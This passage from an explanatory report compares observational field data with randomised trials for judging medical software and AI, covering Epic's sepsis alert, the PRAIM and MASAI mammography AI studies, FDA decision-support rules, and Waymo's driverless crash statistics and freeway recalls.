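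Based on the replications, claims data can be expected to come close to a trial's result when they record the treatment, a genuine alternative treatment and the outcome well, and when patients start both treatments in similar circumstances. Even then the result is sometimes wrong, and outside those conditions it is unreliable. Results also depend heavily on the database. For FLAURA, a lung cancer trial with a hazard ratio of 0.80, the webinar shows results of 0.78, 0.97 and 2.93 from different sources. The team checked data quality without comparing outcomes between treatments. They accepted the source that gave 0.78 and flagged problems in the others.

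Wang and Schneeweiss propose using such comparisons to study new uses of approved drugs, the first purpose that the Cures Act names for real-world evidence. Researchers first imitate a completed trial of the drug and measure how far the claims-data result differs from the trial's. They then study the new use with the same database and methods, and correct the result for the expected error. The correction assumes that the error will be about the same size in both studies, which nobody can check without running a trial of the new use.

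The team tried this with semaglutide, using a trial of the injection to correct a study of the tablet. The estimated error was +0.10 on their scale with one standard method of adjustment and −0.12 with another, so the direction of the correction depended on the method. Both errors were small, and the injection and the tablet contain the same drug. The assumption that the error carries over from one study to another would be less secure for a new use in a different kind of patient. The procedure also requires at least one completed randomised trial to measure the error against.

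## Medical AI: a sepsis alert and the reading of mammograms

Section 3060 of the Cures Act, "Clarifying medical software regulation", also removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell them without FDA review. Most are uncontroversial. The Digital Medicine Society lists programs for running a hospital's administration, tracking fitness, keeping patient records and moving data between systems. Some of this changed little in practice. According to FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone Software* (2017), the FDA had already chosen not to regulate software that only handles data from devices.

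The category that matters most for AI is *clinical decision support*, software that helps a health professional choose a test or treatment. It escapes regulation only if it meets four conditions, which the agency explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
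2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that warns of drug interactions or lists treatments for asthma can qualify, but not one that analyses images such as mammograms or advises patients directly. A tool built on a large language model might qualify. At FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official said that such a tool may meet the fourth condition if it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations.

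Section 3060 comes closest in the Act to permitting untested AI, since qualifying software needs no evidence, randomised or observational. Congress relied instead on a trained person who can review the reasons for a recommendation and reject it. The exemption is therefore of little help to developers whose systems advise the public or work faster than anyone can check.

### The revision of January 2026

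In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions, without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the new guidance with the 2022 version, which treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a particular disease, or a single recommendation instead of a list. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

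For example, a company can now sell a program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA still regulates it, because a doctor may have no time to question the answer. The agency worries about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, which gets worse under time pressure. Officials said at the town hall that not every 24-hour prediction would be regulated for this reason, so the boundary is unclear.

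Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw this tolerance later, because it has not said that such software meets the legal conditions. They agree that the agency used to be too cautious about low-risk software, but they think risk scores may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

The guidance lists a sepsis alarm as an example of software that remains a device. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Hundreds of hospitals already use such an alarm.

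### Accuracy and effect

We can judge a sepsis alert by its *accuracy*, which is how well it identifies the patients who have sepsis, and by its *effect*, which is whether patients do better when their doctors receive it.

Researchers can measure the software's accuracy without randomisation. They run it on every patient, find out later who had sepsis, and count how often it was right. This does not compare treated people with untreated people, so it avoids the confounding that made the useless pill look effective.

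Measuring the software's effect requires comparing patients whose doctors had it with similar patients whose doctors did not. Accuracy alone does not show how much the software helps. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and an alarm flags exactly those 100, but doctors have already started antibiotics for 95 of them, the alarm can help at most five patients.

### Epic's alert on the records of one hospital system

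In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that predicts sepsis. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model by the time of the test. The counts below are derived from the paper's results.

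| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Picking 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model, which caught 33%, was better than chance but not by much.

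The *area under the curve* (AUC), a common summary of accuracy, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Most of the gap came from how sepsis and its onset were defined, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition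 that was not clinically meaningful. The selinexor comparison went wrong for a similar reason, because its result also depended on the start time used.

Only 183 of the patients the model flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. This is the number that matters most for patients, but nobody knows how many of the 183 would have done better if a doctor had acted on the alert.

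The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the same version in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* and found that it caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

This is a success for field data, because researchers used ordinary records, without a trial, to show that the product was poor. But it was slow. The Michigan paper appeared three years after the release, and the researchers worked for a customer, not for the developer or a regulator. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the paper. In the earlier calculation, early release beat a trial only if somebody withdrew most failures after two years.

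### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. Both versions scored the same patients, so the comparison was fair. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

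The new version is clearly better, but these figures overstate its performance in two ways. First, the researchers left out anyone who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count available, because the model's scores are unreliable in such cases. At Michigan, that excluded 30% of all sepsis cases. If the alert caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of the total.

The alerts were also live during the study, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. The study counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs were functioning poorly for a reason other than sepsis, the records would show a case of sepsis that the model had predicted. The researchers think this bias was small, because staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version and the rate of sepsis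 did not change after the new one arrived.

Running a model silently avoids the problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, where the new version scored patients in 198,494 visits and no clinician saw the scores. The team compared three standard definitions of sepsis, which produced 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A model has no single accuracy figure if doctors disagree about what counts as the disease.

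The mix of patients also affects the AUC. About two thirds of the visits in Massachusetts ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and a model can easily tell most of those patients from someone with sepsis. Under the first definition, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 2021 Michigan study covered only hospital stays, so part of the apparent jump from 0.63 to 0.9 comes from testing on patients who are easier to classify.

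Wong and colleagues also found that the score at which the alert caught 60% of cases varied widely between hospitals, with 14 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The researchers recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, but many do not.

### A weak alert that seems to have helped

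None of these studies measured whether patients did better, but one small randomised trial of Epic's model did, as Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports. The trial ran in a Cleveland emergency department from August to December 2019, so it must have used the original version of the model, which did so badly in Michigan that same year.

In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (2022), Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 598 patients to standard care with or without a sepsis alert. The alert put a flag in the patient's record and sent a message to the emergency department's pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next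 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Doctors did not use more antibiotics overall.

The trial was small and took place in one department, and its *p*-value for the time to antibiotics was 0.039, so another trial might not show the same benefit. The benefit may also have come more from the pharmacist than from the model. But an alert can plausibly help even if it is often wrong, provided that someone checks it quickly and false alarms do little harm. The Michigan records could not have shown this, because patients with alerts are sicker than patients without them, and comparing their death rates would have made the alert appear to cause deaths.

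### PRAIM: radiologists choose when to use AI

The same distinction applies to research on breast cancer screening, where much larger studies have measured effects. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to *recall* the woman for more tests. A good system finds more cancers without recalling many more healthy women.

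PRAIM was an observational study of AI in Germany's mammography screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI was Vara MG, and the research team included staff of its maker, Vara. The software tagged some scans as normal and had a "safety net", an alert that appeared if a radiologist judged a scan normal when the software had rated it highly suspicious.

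Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to open the AI viewer. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. The radiologists' choices created two sources of confounding. Some radiologists used the AI more than others, and they may have differed in skill or caution. Radiologists also used it more often for easy scans. The AI tagged 59% of the scans in the AI group as normal, compared with 53% in the control group.

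The researchers knew the second figure because they had run the AI on every woman's scan and hidden the result from radiologists who did not use the viewer. They could therefore adjust for the AI's own opinion of each scan, as well as for the combination of radiologists who read it. They then used each scan's propensity score *e*, here its chance of being in the AI group, to give it a weight:

- 1 − *e* if it was in the AI group
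- *e* if it was in the control group.

Suppose two radiologists use the AI for 800 of 1,000 scans that it tagged as normal. Each of the 800 counts as 0.2 of a scan, and each of the other 200 counts as 0.8, so both groups have a total weight of 160. Scans read by radiologists who always or never used the AI have a weight of zero, because those scans have no counterpart in the other group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
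|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 | +7.7% |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 | +15.8% |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Before adjustment for scan difficulty and differences between radiologists, AI found slightly more cancers but led to many more recalls. After adjustment, it found many more cancers with no increase in recalls. Since the AI group had the easier scans, correcting for difficulty should have raised its recall rate relative to the control group. The rate fell instead, so the correction for radiologists must have had the larger effect. The radiologists who used the AI most often probably recalled more women even without it.

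A result that depends this much on adjustment needs checking, and the researchers checked it in several ways. Adding age, breast density and screening history to the model left the gain in detection at 17.6%. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which the AI could have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. They took this to mean that no confounding remained. But the margin of error ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias of about 10% in either direction could have gone undetected.

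The safety net offers a more direct check on the gain in detection. Radiologists accepted its warning in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, and the second reader would have caught some of those cancers anyway. The adjusted gain is higher, at 1.0 per 1,000, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 1.7. Either the AI also helped in other ways, perhaps by leaving radiologists more time for difficult scans, or the true gain is somewhat below 1.0 per 1,000.

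In PRAIM, radiologists spent 43% less time on the scans that the AI had tagged as normal. This figure does not measure time saved by the AI, because normal scans are quicker to read in any case and the researchers could not time the control group.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have made the woman ill, so finding more cancers does not necessarily mean helping more women. The gain for invasive cancer was 7.8%, with a margin of error that included zero.

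### MASAI: chance decides

MASAI was a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the usual reading by two radiologists. For the others, an AI system scored the scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

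The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The screening missed many of these cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although several headlines announced a 12% cut. There were roughly 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and a difference of this size would often arise by chance (*p* = 0.41). The margin of error runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. This is still valuable because the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

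*Sensitivity*, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The detection rate can be calculated from the sensitivity, *s*, and the rate of interval cancers, *i*, as *i* × *s*/(1 − *s*). This gives 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, which fits Lund University's figure of 29% more cancers. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, which implies about 21 recalls per 1,000 with AI and 20 without.

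| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided on the use of AI | Radiologists, scan by scan | Chance |
| Radiologists per scan with AI | Two | One, or two for the highest scores |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 (adjusted) | About 21 and 20 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Not reported | 1.55 and 1.76 |

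Of the two studies, only MASAI could show how much the additional detection benefited women. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, or 0.6 fewer at the most favourable end of the margin of error. So most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been found within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening, and finding those early may save lives, though others might never have caused harm. Deaths from breast cancer would help to settle whether the additional detection saves lives, but neither study reported them.

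PRAIM's researchers could later count interval cancers using cancer registries, but follow-up alone would not solve the problem of bias. They would be looking for a difference of about 12% with a method whose placebo check could not rule out a bias of about 10%.

PRAIM also lacks follow-up of the scans that nobody found suspicious. The AI tagged 262,055 scans as normal, and radiologists found cancer in only 45 of those women. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found than the control group, and 15% fewer recalls. However, these figures exclude any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which would appear only later, as an interval cancer.

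### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that AI increased detection with little change in recalls, and MASAI's 29% increase lies inside PRAIM's margin of error (5.7% to 30.8%). This is encouraging for observational research, but it is weaker support than a matching pair in RCT-DUPLICATE because the studies differed in both the AI system and how it was used. PRAIM used Vara's system, while Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) reports that MASAI used Transpara. The German radiologists in PRAIM added AI to two human readers, while the Swedish programme in MASAI mostly used it to replace one of them.

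PRAIM had advantages that most observational studies lack. The same radiologists typically read scans both with and without AI, and the AI's score summarised much of what made a scan difficult. AI developers can run a system in the background on people whose care it does not influence. Drug studies have no equivalent, because researchers cannot observe how a patient's body responds to a drug without treating the patient. Researchers studying AI still need to compare outcomes, but running the system in the background can make the comparison much fairer.

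PRAIM covered 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers, so its result is less likely than MASAI's to depend on the habits of one clinic.

PRAIM, the observational study, saved less time over the randomised MASAI trial than their publication dates suggest. The two studies screened women over almost the same period. PRAIM's results came out in January 2025 and MASAI's final results in January 2026, but most of that gap was the wait for interval cancers, which an observational study would also have needed. MASAI took 20 months to randomise more than 100,000 women. When a screening programme already exists and the software is easy to switch on or off, a trial need not delay the answer much.

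### Measuring AI devices in use

A system that was accurate on past records may be less accurate in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 scans from the British National Health Service. The AI identified 54% of the cancers found over 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and it raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it influence anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the thresholds at which the AI flagged a scan as suspicious.

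In 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Routine monitoring should be able to catch a problem like Google's if someone eventually establishes which patients had the disease. It can't show whether patients benefit from a device unless some comparable patients go without it.

A reviewer's conclusion also depends on the form of the data. The device guidance of December 2025 might allow a company to submit only totals. From PRAIM's unadjusted totals, a reviewer would have seen recalls rise by 16% with AI. If the company had sent its adjusted totals instead, the reviewer would have seen recalls fall slightly and could not have checked which result was right.

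A hospital can test whether its own alert helps without a study on MASAI's scale. The Cleveland emergency department ran its trial in five months as a quality improvement project.

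## Driverless cars judged by their crash records

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its public evidence that they are safe is mainly field data. The company counts its cars' crashes and compares them with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, and Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

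Nobody assigned journeys at random to Waymo or to human drivers. The human drivers are an external control, like the Flatiron patients in the selinexor application. The comparison will be misleading if the human drivers drove in more dangerous places than Waymo's cars or if their crashes were recorded differently.

### From crash reports to crash rates

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo takes its own crashes from these reports and sorts them by severity: any injury, an airbag going off, and serious injury or death. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside its cars. It divides the number of crashes in each category by the miles driven to get a crash rate.

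Waymo calculates human drivers' crash rates from police records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven relatively little.

The two rates also have to count the same thing. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human rate has to count crashed vehicles too. Nationally, human drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

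Waymo then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. If human drivers in a city have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet has 2.4 crashes per million miles, its rate is 14% below the city average but 50% below that of human drivers with the same mix of downtown and suburban driving.

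The last correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human rate of injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer. The company makes no such correction for the other two kinds of crash. The counts below are derived from its published figures.

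| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but luck cannot explain most of the gap. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is very probably at least 85%.

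The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

### How much depends on the benchmark

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
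| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate is similar in every city, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the reductions differ mainly because of the benchmark. San Francisco's benchmark may be high because driving there is more dangerous for humans, or because its police record minor injuries more often. A national correction for unreported crashes would not remove a difference in recording between cities. If the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest in the table, applied everywhere, Waymo's overall rate would still be about 66% lower than the human rate.

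Waymo's researchers developed these methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The advantage has lasted as the mileage has grown, so early luck is not a good explanation.

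### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, using claims made by other people against a car's insurance instead of police reports. According to Waymo's summary, the first study, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), found 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers had, and no injury claims, over 3.8 million miles. Three of the study's six authors worked for Waymo.

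A second study, covering 25 million miles, did find some injury claims for Waymo, but 92% fewer than for human-driven cars, along with 88% fewer property claims. Because Waymo's cars are newer than many that people drive, the study also compared them only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims and 86% fewer property claims, so the newness of its cars explains very little of the difference.

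### An independent check

The best outside test is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes by adding an estimate of them to the human total, whereas IIHS removed from the robotaxi total any crash that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. IIHS kept only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies.

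Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Two teams using opposite corrections reached nearly the same answer, so the correction is unlikely to have produced the result.

The IIHS findings were less favourable in individual cities. Waymo's cars had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%, but it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt and covers an earlier period. Waymo may be much better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding minor crashes. Although the IIHS analysis was independent, it relied on crash reports and mileage from Waymo, and the researchers had to decide which crashes a person would have reported.

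### Objections to the comparison

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some critics would prefer to compare Waymo with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles impaired people drive. A rough calculation suggests that the choice of comparison matters little for injuries. If people drive 2% of all miles drunk and are ten times as likely to crash when they do, the average crash rate would be 18% higher than the sober rate. Waymo would then have about 79% fewer injury crashes than sober drivers, compared with 82% fewer than the human average.

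A passenger choosing between Waymo and another taxi might want to know how Waymo compares with professional drivers, but Waymo knows of no public data good enough to show this. A ride-hailing app that offered both could compare them by assigning customers to one or the other at random. If human drivers in the trial crashed at the present benchmark rate, 10 million miles in each group would produce about 38 injury crashes with human drivers and 7 with Waymo, a large enough difference to detect.

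Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark would be too low for a fleet that drives a lot at night and too high for one that avoids it. Some of Waymo's cars travel empty between customers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

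No adjustment can extend the results to places where the cars have not driven. Analysts have noted that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The data also include hardly any driving in snow. An 82% reduction on the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on a winter road in Minnesota.

### The rule of three

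Fatal crashes are so rare that even a long record without one is weak evidence. Suppose that each mile carries the same small chance *p* of a death, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest death rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

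*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. The first Swiss Re study found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 claims per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the policy research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09/100 million), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, later Waymo's, had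 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously.

Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock at RAND calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, a fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

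### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

Waymo's total at the end of June was just short of RAND's 275 million miles. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it probably passed that figure in early July. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Some of its three or so crashes with serious injury or death could have been fatal. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the death rate for different numbers of deaths.

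| Deaths | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

A single death, even one caused by another driver, would therefore add 160 million miles to the requirement. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistical test of deaths.

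The choice of benchmark also matters more here than it did for injuries. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing that share from the human death rate, as a crude estimate for sober drivers, lowers the rate to about 0.64 and raises the requirement to about 466 million miles without a death. RAND's benchmark also doesn't exactly match Waymo's driving, because it covers every kind of road, including freeways and country roads, and counts deaths instead of the vehicles involved in them.

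Other evidence makes it likely that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. If a car avoids 95% of serious crashes, the remaining 5% would have to be unusually deadly for it to kill as many people as human drivers do. The FDA reasons similarly when it grants a drug accelerated approval based on an early measure. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations cover only mistakes that people make, and a driverless car may make new ones.

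The rule of three also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Waymo pools miles driven by many versions of its software, and miles from older versions are useful evidence about the current one only if those versions drive like it. The assumption fails more seriously when the cars start driving on a different kind of road.

### Limiting the harm while the record grew

Waymo collected its field data in stages. It began in 2009 as a Google project, with trained operators at the wheel ready to take over. California law required such operators in the early years. They protect the public but make the data harder to interpret, because when an operator takes over, developers have to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

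California now issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to IIHS, it expanded the service to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 a week in April 2025, and it now gives more than half a million.

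A staged release limits the harm if the cars prove less safe than expected. Human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over the 7.1 million miles in the first paper by Kusano and colleagues. If the cars had been twice as dangerous, they would have had about 40. Those 20 additional crashes would have been a serious harm, but far smaller than the harm from selling the same software to millions of drivers. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies of this kind, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

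Waymo says it decides whether new software is safe enough before release, using simulations, other tests and a formal *safety case*, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It uses crash rates later to check that process, so the crash record did not justify the first driverless rides. Waymo is therefore a good precedent for widening the use of an AI system based on field data, but not for releasing one without other evidence.

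The company also cites a later RAND study, which modelled the release of driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers. In the model, releasing them early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier calculation of lives saved by approving a drug at once. The study assumes that the cars are already slightly safer than human drivers, which is the hardest thing to establish at the start.

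### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in late 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove past signs marking closed freeway ramps and entered lanes closed for construction. The company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June after more than a dozen such incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It updated the software and returned to freeways in July.

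The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

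Two recalls followed, each covering 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in the documents for one recall, Waymo listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November.

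None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so none would have appeared in a crash rate, even if Waymo's published comparison had included freeways. If one car had injured a construction worker, the total would have risen from about 183 injury crashes to 184, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a situation that the car handles badly if that situation is rare enough, and an average can hide rare harms from language models in the same way.

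Regulators found the problem because they looked at individual incidents and asked what could have happened. They acted within a week of the incident at Burlingame. Many hospitals were much slower to stop using Epic's original sepsis model. California had the advantage of a permit that it could restrict to certain roads, and Waymo could change every car in its fleet at once.

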